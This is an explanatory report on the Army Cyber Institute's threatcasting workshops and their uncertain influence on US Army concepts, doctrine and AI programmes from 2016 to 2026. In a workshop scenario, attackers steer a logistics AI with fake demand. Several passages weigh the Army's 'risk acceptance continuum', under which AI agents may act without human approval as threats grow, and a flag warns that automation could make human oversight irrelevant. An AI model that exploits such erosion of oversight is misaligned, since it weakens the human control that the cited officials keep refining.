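# The Army Cyber Institute's influence on US Army futures thinking and AI strategy

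## The Army Cyber Institute, threatcasting and the Army's futures offices

The Army Cyber Institute is the US Army's research centre on cyber conflict, at the US Military Academy in West Point, New York. Its soldiers and civilians study how digital technology may change war over the next five to ten years, teach cadets, and advise the parts of the Army that fight and train in cyberspace. In 2016 the institute began running "threatcasting" workshops, in which officers, academics, business people and a comics writer imagined threats about ten years ahead, then worked backwards to what someone could do about them today. Other Army offices are formally responsible for thinking about future war, and they write the official accounts of how the Army expects to fight. It is hard to establish how far the institute has changed what those offices write, or what the Army teaches and decides about AI,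 because the institute can only advise.

The Army founded the Army Cyber Institute in 2012. Beum (2020), in *Why cyber?*, describes its two main partners, Army Cyber Command on the operational side and the Cyber Center of Excellence on the institutional side. Both have current operations to manage, while the institute looks further ahead at where technology is going, what it will do for the Army, and how an enemy could use it. The Army chose West Point as the institute's home for the academy's expertise and its influence on future leaders, and the institute supplies instructors to nine academic departments there.

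The Army Cyber Institute is small. It had roughly 50 people in 2017, according to CBS News' *Can this army think tank save us from a dark digital future?*, first published by CNET. Two years later the trade publication C4ISRNET put the staff at 70. The institute's web page, *About the ACI*, gives its mandate as research, outreach and the exchange of information, and says it offers "insights and recommendations" to the force proponent, the Army's term for the office responsible for developing a given branch. Nothing in that mandate lets the institute command operational forces or write doctrine, so it depends on other offices to act on its recommendations.

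### The 2016 workshop

Brian David Johnson, the first futurist at the chipmaker Intel and later futurist in residence at Arizona State University, adapted threatcasting from a technique he had long used to help technology companies look ahead. He worked on it with the US Air Force Academy before bringing it to West Point, where the first workshop ran for two days in August 2016.

Johnson's account of the workshop, *A Widening Attack Plain*, lists 25 participants, 13 of them from the institute. The others included people from Citigroup and the New York Police Department, a soldier from the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade, and Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics. None listed an affiliation with Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the headquarters that then ran the Army's doctrine and training. For the workshop to have shaped official thinking, the people who wrote doctrine would have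 had to hear of it afterwards.

The participants began with seven research inputs. Steven Neuberg, a social psychologist, explained how people detect threats and why they struggle to look far ahead. He compared threat detection to a smoke detector, which manufacturers set to go off too often because missing a deadly fire is worse than an annoying false alarm. Sharon Rice, a supply chain expert, explained that a chain is only as secure as its smallest supplier, and that hackers broke into the retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor. Johnson spoke on machines that sense their surroundings and respond to the people using them. Fernando Maymi, the institute's deputy director, presented a project done for the Army on ground war around 2050. The trends it listed included automated decision making and misinformation as a weapon. Two more speakers covered terrorists'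 use of technology and the internet's lack of built-in security, and the last input was a set of five published scenarios for 2020 from the University of California, Berkeley.

Seven teams then rolled dice to draw one idea from each input and built a story around the combination. Every story had to be about a person in a place doing a thing, and show how a cyber threat changed that person's life. The workshop produced fourteen of these stories.

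The teams then turned to backcasting, the half of the method meant to make it useful. Each team worked back from its imagined 2026 to the present and sorted what it found into gates and flags. Gates are actions the Army could take to disrupt the threat, soften it or recover from it. Flags are events the Army could not control but could watch for, and they are usually irreversible. Participants also set milestones for four and eight years out so that someone could later check progress. Finally, they looked for patterns across all fourteen futures. Johnson states that no single future is correct and that the value lies in the aggregate.

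### From smart refrigerators to an encryption standard

In one of the fourteen, set in 2025, Mike supervises a distribution centre near the port of Red Hook, Brooklyn, where AI runs the logistics and leaves him little to do. One autumn day the system registers an enormous demand for milk. Terrorists sponsored by a fictitious country, Kraznovia, have hired a network of millions of hacked smart refrigerators and made them all order dairy products by express delivery.

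The milk is a diversion. A port worker, who thinks he is talking to reporters, has told the terrorists that two of the port's three radiation scanners are down. They can also see the region's supply chain through a small firm in New Jersey, and know that the replacement detectors are waiting in Pennsylvania. The logistics software, designed to maximise profit, assigns its trucks to groceries instead of the detectors. The port falls back on checking a fraction of the containers by hand, which gives the terrorists a 90 per cent chance of getting a dirty bomb through. The bomb explodes early, before reaching the city centre, but still causes mass casualties.

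In the story, the terrorists can watch the logistics system but never alter it. Once they know what it is optimising for, they feed it demand that makes it do the wrong thing while following its own rules. Johnson calls this class of weakness "Efficiency is Easy to Hack".

*A Widening Attack Plain* pools its flags and gates across all fourteen futures, so matching them to Mike's story takes some judgement, but several clearly fit. The flags include a hack of Amazon's supply chain, attackers misusing a harmless product, and automation so capable that human oversight becomes irrelevant or too expensive. The gates include steps the Army could take. It could work towards a standard for end-to-end encryption in critical infrastructure and connected devices, using its own systems to demonstrate the benefits, argue for international standards on automation and human control, and help trade associations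 write security into their plans. The Army was to study past breakdowns in factories, trains and subways by 2020 for lessons about automated supply chains, and the trade associations were to put hardware and cyber standards into practice by 2024.

Much of this was outside the Army's control. Johnson divides the gates into direct action, collaboration and influence, calls direct action the easiest, and suggests putting more effort into the other two. He also concedes that the Army and the Defense Department cannot defend large parts of the "attack plain", his term for the growing area open to attackers. If a trade association did tighten its standards, the Army's own papers might never record it.

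To reach the Army, the institute planned to brief senior leaders, interest cadets and war college students in the findings, and try to get some of the gates onto the list of strategic issues that the Army's chief of staff publishes each year. The Army's later documents would show what came of these plans. The institute also promised two workshops a year for five years, run from a new Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State, when it announced the report in Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017). In 2019 its director, Col. Andrew Hall, told C4ISRNET that he hoped the workshops would give the head of Army Cyber Command a good answer about what to work on for 2030.

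Outsiders had doubts from the start. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told CNET that people had talked of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" for 25 years while neglecting the ordinary data theft already happening. Chase Cunningham, an analyst at Forrester, thought threats change too fast to forecast more than a couple of years out. Johnson and the institute's Maj. Natalie Vanatta replied that they revise their forecasts as events come in. That is a fair answer to Cunningham but a weaker one to Alperovitch, whose complaint is about where attention goes. A vivid story about refrigerators could well draw attention away from such theft, even if its author never meant it as a prediction.

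### The forecast meets 2026

The workshop got a good deal right about AI in 2026. Its participants expected AI to keep watch over the whole attack plain, for attackers and defenders alike, and either alert people to weak points or act by itself. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Task Force Lexington had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts. The Army has also picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support Project Griffin, an AI-enabled cybersecurity effort, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). The participants also worried that the world had no accepted norm for keeping humans "in or on the loop". That question remains open, and *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder,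 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, spoke of constantly refining human oversight of AI. The forecast that attackers would use false data as a weapon is harder to judge, because it had partly come true before anyone made it. Johnson's own example dates from 2013, when hackers posted a false report of an attack on the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account and briefly wiped $136 billion off the S&P 500. The correct forecasts don't show that the workshop influenced the Army, since Army Cyber Command had ample reason to want AI agents by 2026 and would probably have wanted them without the workshop. A forecast that proves wrong may still have been useful, because people who heed a warning may prevent what it describes, although, as CBS News observed, nobody may ever know.

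### The Army's futures offices

For most of the institute's life, the offices it needed to reach were TRADOC and, from 2018, Army Futures Command. TRADOC ran training and education and wrote doctrine, the Army's guidance on how to fight now. It also assessed the "operational environment", the Army's term for the conditions in which its forces will have to fight. Army Futures Command wrote concepts, which are proposals for how the Army might fight in future and help determine which weapons and units it will want. It also ran experiments and drew up requirements for new equipment.

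TRADOC also ran Mad Scientist, a public programme of conferences, contests, a blog and a podcast on future warfare. It was the part of the official Army closest in spirit to threatcasting. A list of its blog posts at the University of California, Santa Barbara includes a science fiction writing contest for 2019, three futurist scenarios about cities, and a piece on AI as a commander's "indispensable marshal". Such posts and stories are not binding, but an analyst who reads them may later help write binding documents.

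On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on Army reform that ordered the service to merge Futures Command with TRADOC (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2025) describes the memorandum for Congress. The Army closed TRADOC on 26 September 2025, after more than 52 years, and Futures Command on 2 October, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army stands up Transformation and Training Command* (2025). The merged headquarters, Transformation and Training Command, opened in Austin, Texas, the same day. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three commands beneath it, for recruiting, combined arms, and futures and concepts.

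Doctrine, education and training went to Combined Arms Command, according to ExecutiveGov. Concepts, experiments and requirements went to Futures and Concepts Command at Fort Eustis, Virginia, which has over 25,000 personnel, according to *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (Borgeson, 2026). Neither of Borgeson's announcements mentions Mad Scientist.

Futures and Concepts Command kept its name for about a year. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that an Army memorandum of 1 October 2026 ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that the existing command would take the new title. *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a three-star general will lead the command and that it will start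 with autonomous systems for corps, the Army's large field formations. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) links the command to the Defense Department's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The reshuffle makes the institute's influence harder to trace. An officer who attended a workshop while at TRADOC may now work in a different command, and a concept that began under one headquarters may come out under another. The reshuffle also added a reference to autonomous machines to the title of the Army's main concepts office, possibly for reasons unrelated to any workshop.

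### Contact, uptake and adoption

"Influence" is too broad a term to be useful unless it is divided into kinds. The weakest kind is contact, in which people from the institute and the rest of the Army take part in the same activity. In September 2025, for example, Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor, who counsels the Secretary of the Army on cyber policy, budget and readiness, visited West Point, where he watched an electronic warfare demonstration and joined a roundtable at the institute. Minton (2025), in *Army Principal Cyber Advisor engages cadets and faculty during West Point visit*, quotes the institute's director, Robert Barnsby, on how it might help the Army with AI, among other subjects. Pugh is the sort of official the institute would want to reach, but the visit shows only that they talked.

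Uptake, the next step, means that somebody outside the institute uses or cites its material, for instance by assigning a threatcasting report to a class or quoting one in a study. Adoption means that a method, text, plan or decision changed. An example would be if a command began to use threatcasting for its own planning or wrote one of the 2016 gates into policy. These steps do not have to happen in order. A staff officer can download and use a report without meeting anyone from West Point, and years of meetings may not change any Army document.

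A claim that the institute influenced a later result needs two kinds of support. Dated records must show that the institute's work came first and connect it to the result, through a citation, an acknowledgement, a shared author or a participant who went on to draft the text. There must also be reason to think the result would have been different without the institute. Resemblance alone establishes neither, and it is common in this field. For example, Maymi's list of trends, which included automated decisions and misinformation, came into the 2016 workshop from another project done for the Army, so an Army paper that later raised the same concerns could have taken them directly from that project.

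The evidence would be much stronger if the person who made a decision said where the idea came from. Unusual wording can also help. Most writers on cyber security use the term "attack surface", so an Army document that used "attack plain" would point back to West Point in a way that a general warning about AI could not.

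## Evidence from joint workshops and exercises

On 13 and 14 September 2016, the institute and TRADOC's intelligence staff co-sponsored "The 2050 Cyber Army", a Mad Scientist conference at West Point. On the first morning, Brian David Johnson briefed the staff on early findings from the August threatcasting workshop. An official from Army Futures Command attended the institute's online workshop on China in 2021, and the institute took part in an AI exercise at the Pentagon in 2026. The 2026 exercise led to the best-documented change in Army practice, but the institute's role in that exercise is harder to identify than its role in the earlier events.

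### The 2050 Cyber Army

The organisers asked what cyberspace would look like between 2040 and 2050, how the Army could build a force to dominate it, and how the Army should work with industry, universities and allies. They gathered answers from six submitted papers, an online survey, ten speakers and six panels. TRADOC's intelligence staff, the G-2, compiled these in *The 2050 Cyber Army*, dated 7 November 2016.

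Institute staff did much of the hosting. They were six of the 35 presenters listed in the report's appendix, and they moderated four of the six panels. Maj. Natalie Vanatta opened both days, and the director, Col. Andrew Hall, spoke on partnerships and closed the conference. Institute staff contributed less of the written material. One of the six papers had an institute author, Maj. Brian Schultz. He and Blake Rhoades argued that cyber officers need short courses in strategy and policy by mid-career. None of the 13 named survey contributors gave the institute as an affiliation. Three contractors, not the institute, wrote up the results with help from five note-takers from TRADOC's intelligence staff.

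Johnson's talk still clearly influenced the analysts, who studied the future operational environment for TRADOC. They cite it in only ten of their 185 endnotes, but they use it to support all five attributes by which they describe the future of cyberspace (ubiquity, volatility, uncertainty, complexity and convergence). Under complexity, they warn that the more efficient automated systems become, the easier they will be to hack, which is the lesson of the port and the milk orders. They also explain gates and flags. An appendix sorts the conference's ideas under the Army's 20 "warfighting challenges", its standing list of problems to solve, and places threatcasting under the challenge of developing adaptive leaders. Their work appeared three months before the Army Cyber Institute released the full workshop report.

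The analysts used "attack surface" rather than Johnson's term "attack plain", even in a passage that cites him. A search of later Army documents for his phrase would miss a case like this one.

It is less clear whether the report would have been different without him. On 21 October 2016, while the analysts were writing, attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked video recorders, cameras and routers to overload Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic. Twitter, PayPal and Spotify almost stopped working. The analysts devote their conclusion to the attack. Even without a story about refrigerators, anyone writing about cyberspace that autumn had good reason to worry about connected devices.

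Readers could easily mistake the report's five alternative futures for a product of the conference:

- **Status Quo:** crime and espionage continue, without massive cyber wars between states.
- **Conflict Domain:** cyberspace sees the full range of human conflict, as land and sea do.
- **Balkanization:** the internet breaks up into national networks.
- **Paradise:** new technology or cooperation makes attacks extremely difficult.
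- **Cybergeddon:** attackers keep the network in near-permanent disruption.

These five futures differ mainly in whether attackers or defenders have the better technology. The analysts took them from a 2011 Atlantic Council paper by Jason Healey, and they acknowledged that the conference had not been explicitly asked to imagine such futures. They agreed with Healey that Conflict Domain was the most likely, because the conference's participants also thought attackers had the advantage, and they suggested that the Army run wargames on all five. Because the futures were borrowed, they are poor evidence of the institute's influence, although they appear in a report on a conference it co-sponsored.

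AI came up often but had no panel of its own. The panels covered workforce culture, education, hackers, junior talent, partnerships and who would defend the nation in 2050. The analysts expected commanders to share more of their decisions with AI. Greg Conti of the security firm IronNet told the conference that humans would authorise responses in advance and machines would carry them out at machine speed. The analysts took the term "sentient tools" from a separate paper by Johnson and used it for the kind of machines he had described at the August workshop. They wanted AI in training simulations, and they suggested that the Army study whether long exposure to such technology weakens soldiers' memory and capacity for deep learning. Most of this was sensible, but so general that an Army planner could have agreed with all of it without changing anything.

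TRADOC G-2 explained the difficulty of writing doctrine for cyberspace more clearly than it explained how to overcome it. Much military theory rests on physical ideas such as position and centre of gravity, which are only metaphors on a computer network. The analysts asked what doctrine can mean when the best attack is one nobody has seen before. They thought the Army would still have to define manoeuvre in cyberspace, and predicted that deception would become a routine part of cyber operations and often their main purpose.

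The most concrete advice was about talent. One suggestion was that the Army stop recruiting at shopping malls and look for cyber aptitude in middle and high schools. Others were that it commission specialists directly, as it does doctors and dentists, and let people move back and forth between the Defense Department and private industry. The suggestions about schools and direct commissions came from a sergeant and a captain on a panel that Schultz moderated, and the institute's role was to give them a hearing with senior officers.

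The survey adds little. Sixteen people sent in 33 responses, which ranged from machines that take payment in bitcoin to software that would detect an enemy's intent from his voice. No response fell into the survey's robotics category. At least five of the contributors had also written conference papers, so the survey was not much of an independent check on those papers.

The analysts intended their report to inform TRADOC's study of the future operational environment and the Army's "campaign of learning", its programme of experiments and studies. Whether later official texts drew on it has to be checked in those texts.

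### The 2021 workshop on China

In April 2021 the institute held an online threatcasting workshop with the 75th Innovation Command, a unit of reservists. According to *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats* (Beum, 2021), 23 people attended from 13 organisations in the Defense Department, universities and industry. Participants were to assume that China had become the world's dominant power and replaced Western institutions, law and values with its own, and then consider how it might have used information to get there. Maj. Jessica Dawson, who led the institute's research on information warfare, said that other studies had looked at military or economic conflict with China, but that nobody in the American security system was in charge of information. She credited Capt. Maxim Kovalsky of the 75th with organising the workshop.

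Michael Dennis, chief of strategic futures at Army Futures Command, was among the participants. His commander had told his team to explore "what could be", and Dennis said he wanted to learn the method and see whether the command could use parts of it in its own analysis of the future operational environment. His position and his interest in adopting the method made him an excellent contact for the institute. But Beum, the institute's public affairs officer, published the article before the workshop took place, so it records what Dennis hoped to do but not what he concluded.

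The workshop very probably led to a report the following year, *Powerful Narratives* (Brown, Kovalsky and colleagues, 2022), which used threatcasting to explore how China might employ information to become the leading power by 2035. The report shares the workshop's subject, and its remark that 2035 was fourteen years away dates the project to 2021. Kovalsky is one of its four authors, though Dennis is not. Brown and colleagues worked through nearly two dozen imagined futures and recommended ways for the United States and its allies to disrupt the threats or recover from them. The institute sponsored and published the report, which was not peer reviewed. A notice from the University of Texas, a co-author's university, titled *Professor Avramov Publishes Report on China’s Rise at Army Cyber Institute* (2022), highlights a finding about how the Chinese Communist Party controls the national narrative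 to legitimise its rule.

The workshop is a documented contact, but there is no clear public sign that Army Futures Command went on to adopt any part of the method. In late 2022 its leaders decided that they needed a "running estimate", an assessment that staff keep up to date, of the challenges facing the Army of 2040. The command described this work in a press release, which Soldier Systems Daily reposted as *Rigorous Analysis of Future Operational Environment Informs Army Readiness*. Gen. James Rainey, who then led the command, said the aim was to avoid getting the future badly wrong and to adapt faster than the enemy. Johnson had similarly told the 2016 conference that threatcasting is a way to understand the future, not predict it. The similarity is weak evidence of a connection, because professional futurists often say such things and the command credited its own leaders with seeing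 the need. Dennis's team could still have tried backcasting internally without telling outsiders.

Arizona State University's *Cyber Threatcasting* records $268,034 in funding from Army Materiel Command for the partnership between the university's Threatcasting Lab and the institute from June 2019 to October 2021. Someone in the Army evidently thought the partnership was worth funding, although paying for workshops is a much smaller commitment than acting on their findings.

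### The AI tabletop exercises

In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 technology chief executives for the first AI tabletop exercise, a discussion of an imagined crisis. The exercise launched Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). ARIA was to supply AI models to front-line units, automate parts of the budget process with AI agents, and use AI to manage supply chains. The Army's account mentions the institute only in connection with the second exercise.

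That half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 dealt only with cyber defence. The office of Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor, hosted it, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent policy group, designed and moderated it. The U.S. Army release names US Cyber Command, Army Cyber Command and the institute as partners. Fourteen executives attended. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies, along with smaller firms such as Darktrace and Veria Labs, and two more that asked not to be named.

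In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war, and the enemy was using AI to launch waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. Pugh wanted tools that companies had already built. Unlike a threatcasting workshop, the exercise gave participants a single ready-made future, one year away, and the organisers were looking for products to buy. The institute may have influenced the design, but the exercise shows no sign of threatcasting, its best-known method.

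Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left with a list of 19 points, none of them a product. He told reporters the biggest was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. He asked his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", under which an agent could have more freedom as the danger grew. Pugh said the Army was already very good at using AI to detect intrusions and now wanted agents that would also respond. In peacetime, an agent might spot an intruder and wait for a person to decide, while under heavy attack it might shut the intruder out by itself. A version of this argument had come up at West Point ten years earlier. Besides Conti's remark about machine speed, an audience member in 2016 complained that a private can shoot someone, while "shooting" electrons needs the approval of a three- or four-star general. No published account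 links the two discussions, and anyone defending a network against fast automated attacks would soon face the same question.

The Army then set up a programme to act on the lessons, which Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* calls Project ARDCS. Pugh said in August 2026 that the exercise had identified between 17 and 20 capabilities or efforts worth pursuing, and that the Army had started with three:

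- **Project Griffin:** AI agents that find threats on Army networks and act against them.
- **Deception:** AI agents for deceiving attackers.
- **Auditing:** AI agents that check the security of the Army's suppliers and of its own network.

He wanted monthly progress reports, with everyone who could clear an obstacle in the same room. Harper, who gives the programme's name as ARDS, reports that Griffin drew more than 100 submissions and that the pilot is worth $2.6 million. Amazon Web Services, one of the two companies the Army chose in October, had taken part in the exercise. The Army had talked in April of pilots within 30 to 90 days, but it took almost four months just to invite proposals for Griffin.

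This counts as adoption, because the Army started and funded a programme to address what it had learned at the exercise. The institute's contribution is less clear. Of these accounts, only the Army release names the institute, and the word "partner" could mean that its researchers helped write the scenario or only that somebody from West Point attended. Harper connects Griffin with Pugh, Army Cyber Command and the project manager for cyber warfare. Without the institute, the exercise would still have had its host, designer and executives, and a general taking notes.

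The Army also faced strong outside pressure. Axios noted that the exercise followed the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber, AI models that had Washington rushing to prepare for a wave of AI-driven attacks. Eubank said that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

### How far to trust the attendance records

The list of 35 presenters for the 2016 conference omits David Tohn and Alex Cochran, who are on the agenda, and Dave Alberts, whose panel comments TRADOC G-2 cites. Adding them hardly changes the institute's share, but small differences in such counts mean little because the lists can be wrong.

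A bigger problem is that the Army supplied nearly all the evidence of the institute's part in these events. The co-sponsor wrote the 2016 report, the institute's public affairs officer wrote the 2021 article, and Army Public Affairs issued the 2026 release. These accounts are probably reliable about who took part, since the people named could object, but they are much less useful for judging the results. Public affairs officers thank partners and quote people who are looking forward to an event, and they are unlikely to announce that a command tried a method and dropped it. These accounts could also understate the institute's influence, because an analyst who rewrote a briefing after a workshop would have had no reason to publicize it. Independent reporting only partly solves this, because Breaking Defense and Axios relied largely on what Pugh and Eubank told reporters two days after the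 2026 exercise.

Planning notes for the 2026 scenario would show whether anyone at the institute worked on it. For 2021, Dennis would be the most useful source, because he could say what his team did with threatcasting after the workshop.

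## Evidence from Army concepts, doctrine and AI policy texts

On 7 October 2019 TRADOC published Pamphlet 525-92, *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare*, which describes the conditions the Army would face up to 2050. The pamphlet does not refer to the Army Cyber Institute, threatcasting or the 2016 conference at West Point, although it is one of the most likely places to find any influence of the institute's early work on official thinking. TRADOC's intelligence staff, the G-2, was responsible for the pamphlet and had earlier co-sponsored the conference and written the report on it. The pamphlet applies to every Army office that develops doctrine, training, equipment or leaders, so ideas in it could spread widely.

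### The sources of the 2019 pamphlet

TRADOC described the pamphlet as the result of five years' work and credited Mad Scientist with "critical inputs, thoughts, and lessons about the future". It also credited Army Futures Command's wargames and TRADOC analysts' tracking of twelve trends. The credit covers the whole Mad Scientist programme, so it could include West Point without naming it.

Six of the 18 footnotes cite the same Mad Scientist conference, "The Strategic Security Environment in 2025 and Beyond", held at Georgetown University in August 2016. They refer to papers on infrastructure and the "human domain" of war, among others, and to talks by Paul Horn and Peter Singer. None cites the West Point conference held five weeks later.

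The analysts already had the G-2's own West Point report when they drew on the Georgetown conference instead. One of their notes cites a study of Chinese military modernization dated 5 December 2016, four weeks after the date on the West Point report, and another cites an article from May 2017. They may have found a conference on the whole strategic environment more useful than one on cyberspace.

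Still, the footnotes are an incomplete record of the text's sources. None cites anything dated after May 2017, yet the pamphlet discusses deepfakes, a word that only came into use in late 2017. Somebody evidently updated the text without adding sources for the new material.

One of TRADOC's passages on deepfakes is among the closest to the institute's concerns. It warned that public information about soldiers and their families made "personalized warfare" likely, and that a deploying force would be vulnerable all the way back to soldiers' homes. Johnson had raised a similar danger in *A Widening Attack Plain*. He thought the Army had little role in protecting individuals from attackers who singled them out online, but might have one when the victim was a soldier or a soldier's relative. A reader of both texts could easily suppose that one had led to the other.

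The pamphlet's concern about families looks at least as likely to have come from Army work on future installations. In a January 2018 bulletin, the U.S. Army (2018) reported that Mad Scientist's conferences the year before had helped its civilian leadership develop a strategy for future installations and "strategic support rear areas". West Point co-hosted none of those conferences. The pamphlet uses nearly the same term, "Strategic Support Area", for the zone that includes soldiers' homes.

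Other resemblances are weaker still. The workshop report and the pamphlet both refer to an "Internet of Everything", but the phrase was already in wide commercial use. TRADOC also warned of the "balkanization" of the internet. The G-2 may well have taken that word from its West Point report, where it came from Jason Healey's five futures rather than the institute.

A better test is whether the pamphlet contains the workshop's more distinctive ideas, especially its warnings that attackers could feed machines false data and turn a system's efficiency against it.

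TRADOC thought AI might be the most disruptive technology of our time and expected it to collect and sort battlefield intelligence at machine speed. Its main worry about data was that a narrow AI would have too little to work with in some places. It did mention fake data, but as something that misleads people and erodes their trust in government, and it discussed ways to deceive an enemy's sensors. It did not discuss exploiting a system's efficiency, even though it listed eight parts of American life that an enemy could disrupt, including the food supply and transport.

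This absence is stronger evidence than the missing footnotes, because an idea borrowed without citation would almost certainly still appear in the text.

### The cyberspace concepts

The Army's concepts for cyberspace are closer to the institute's field. TRADOC issued one covering 2025 to 2040 on 9 January 2018, about eleven months after the institute released the workshop report. In an extract published by the Federation of American Scientists (2018), TRADOC warned that every device is a potential vulnerability, so the number of targets through which an enemy could reach Army networks would grow exponentially.

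This warning is close to the central idea of *A Widening Attack Plain*, which was published earlier. But the Dyn attack could equally well have prompted it, and the emphasis is different. Johnson wrote mostly about defending civilian life, while TRADOC was concerned with the Army's own networks and saw the spread of devices partly as an opportunity, because enemies would also come to depend on them.

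Army Futures Command's Futures and Concepts Center released a later concept, the *Army Futures Command Concept for Cyberspace and Electromagnetic Operations 2028*, on 8 July 2021. That was about three months after the institute's workshop on China, which Michael Dennis of Futures Command had joined. The workshop is unlikely to have shaped the concept. The approved file is dated 29 June, so drafting was probably well advanced when the workshop met, and the workshop looked as far ahead as 2035, seven years beyond the date in the concept's title. The institute's earlier reports had more time to reach the drafters, but that does not show that the drafters used them.

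### Two recommendations from 2016

The workshop report made specific requests of the Army, so it is possible to check whether the Army acted on them as well as whether later texts resemble the report. One request was for the Army to champion a national centre for sharing information about cyber threats. Johnson suggested modelling it on the existing information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same industry warn each other about attacks. The new centre would also accept reports from universities and the general public, and let contributors see each other's reports. He called it a "community bulletin board for cyber". The participants wanted a framework for it within four years and detailed requirements within eight.

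TRADOC's 2019 list of the eight vulnerable parts of civilian life was a natural place to propose the recommended centre, but TRADOC did not propose one. This is only slight evidence that the recommendation failed, because the participants wanted a national body with the Army as its advocate, and a civilian agency could have built one without any mention in an account of future war. Crediting the institute with such a body would require some record of the Army arguing for it.

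The participants also wanted the Army to develop guidelines on which tasks to automate and what safeguards to require. Their plan included a way to measure the ratio of automation to human backup in a system. Critical systems might then have to keep a minimum ratio. This was also a goal for the first four years.

In October 2019, with less than a year of that period left, TRADOC was still asking whether it is legal to use autonomous robots against human soldiers, and whether it is ethical to send a soldier into danger when a robot could go instead. It expected different countries and groups to answer differently and gave no answers of its own, which is reasonable in a document meant to describe future conditions, since setting rules is a job for policy. But the pamphlet contains no sign that anyone was working on the ratio.

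The closest later match is the "risk acceptance continuum" that Lt. Gen. Eubank asked his staff to work out after the 2026 tabletop exercise. But the workshop's participants wanted a minimum level of human involvement in critical systems, while Eubank's scale would let human involvement shrink as an attack got worse. If his scale derives from the 2016 idea, the idea had changed a great deal by then.

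Military policy on human control also has an older source, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. First issued in 2012, it required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An Army planner writing about human control after 2016 would probably have started with the directive, because it was binding and the workshop report was not. A later rule about keeping humans in the loop would therefore be weak evidence of the institute's influence, while a rule that set a minimum ratio of human backup to automation would be much stronger evidence.

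### What Mad Scientist changed

In its early years, the institute's best-documented route into TRADOC was through Mad Scientist, so Mad Scientist's own influence matters. The U.S. Army's 2018 bulletin said the programme's 2017 conferences "assisted in the development" of the Army's robotics strategy and of Multi-Domain Battle, its concept for combining operations on land, at sea, and in the air, space and cyberspace. The Army also credited that year's conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises with informing its modernization priorities and its investments in science and technology.

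Even if all of this is right, little of the credit goes to West Point, because the three conferences took place with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, NASA's Langley Research Center and Georgetown University. The bulletin also gives no example of a passage or decision that changed. One conference was titled "Visualizing Multi-Domain Battle 2030-2050", so the concept must already have existed in some form, and the participants could at most have improved it.

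The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), part of a review of how the Army's research programmes could prevent technological surprise, gave a much less flattering account. The committee admired Mad Scientist for producing imaginative work with very few staff, but found no "pipeline" to turn the programme's scenarios or technologies into real-world solutions. Its source was Matthew Santaspirt, Mad Scientist's deputy director, whose account is more credible than an outsider's complaint would be because he had every reason to talk up the programme's results. The committee also heard that it was hard to get new scenarios into wargames, because wargames are usually closed systems.

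The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The committee was studying science and technology, and it formally found no substantive evidence of integration between that side of the Army and the people who develop its futures. It did not examine whether Mad Scientist had influenced doctrine. It accepted that the Army's methods for studying the future help to shape the service in all aspects, but complained that almost none of them produced anything precise enough for scientists to use. A conference could therefore help a concept writer with a paragraph about robots without giving a laboratory anything specific to build.

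The accounts do conflict over research spending. In 2018 the Army said that Mad Scientist had informed its investments in science and technology, but the committee, which took evidence in March 2025, could find no mechanism for this. A link might have existed in 2017 and later lapsed, but it is more likely that "informed" meant only that some of the people who decided on investments had heard the talks.

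Brian David Johnson was one of four futurists on an expert panel that spoke to the National Academies committee. Another panellist, Cyndi Coon, was also from Arizona State. The committee's report, written to advise the Army, lists "threat/future casting" as a standard method alongside horizon scanning and scenario planning. This is a form of uptake, and Johnson's presence may explain it. But the committee did not mention the institute. It identified three principal futures programmes in the Army: Mad Scientist, and Focused Excursions and the Future Studies Program, both under Futures Command.

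Nine years after the institute's first workshop, the committee was looking for work like the institute's but did not list it among the Army's futures programmes. Citing the panel that included Johnson, the committee described Mad Scientist as apparently the Army's only forecasting effort with a suitably diverse group of participants, although the institute's first workshop had drawn on a similar mix of people. The committee may have thought of threatcasting as a university method, or the institute's workshops may no longer have been prominent enough for anyone to mention.

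Missing citations are also weak evidence of a lack of influence. According to the review, the Army develops and refines its main concept of future war through the Future Studies Program, which typically meets at the SECRET level. Even Army scientists generally cannot access its reports. If an officer brought an idea from a threatcasting report into one of those meetings, the public version of the concept might not show it. The committee recommended a system for sharing and tracking insights so that good ideas would not end up "on the cutting room floor". Without one, the Army itself may be unable to trace many of the ideas from its workshops.

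### A request from the Cyber Center of Excellence

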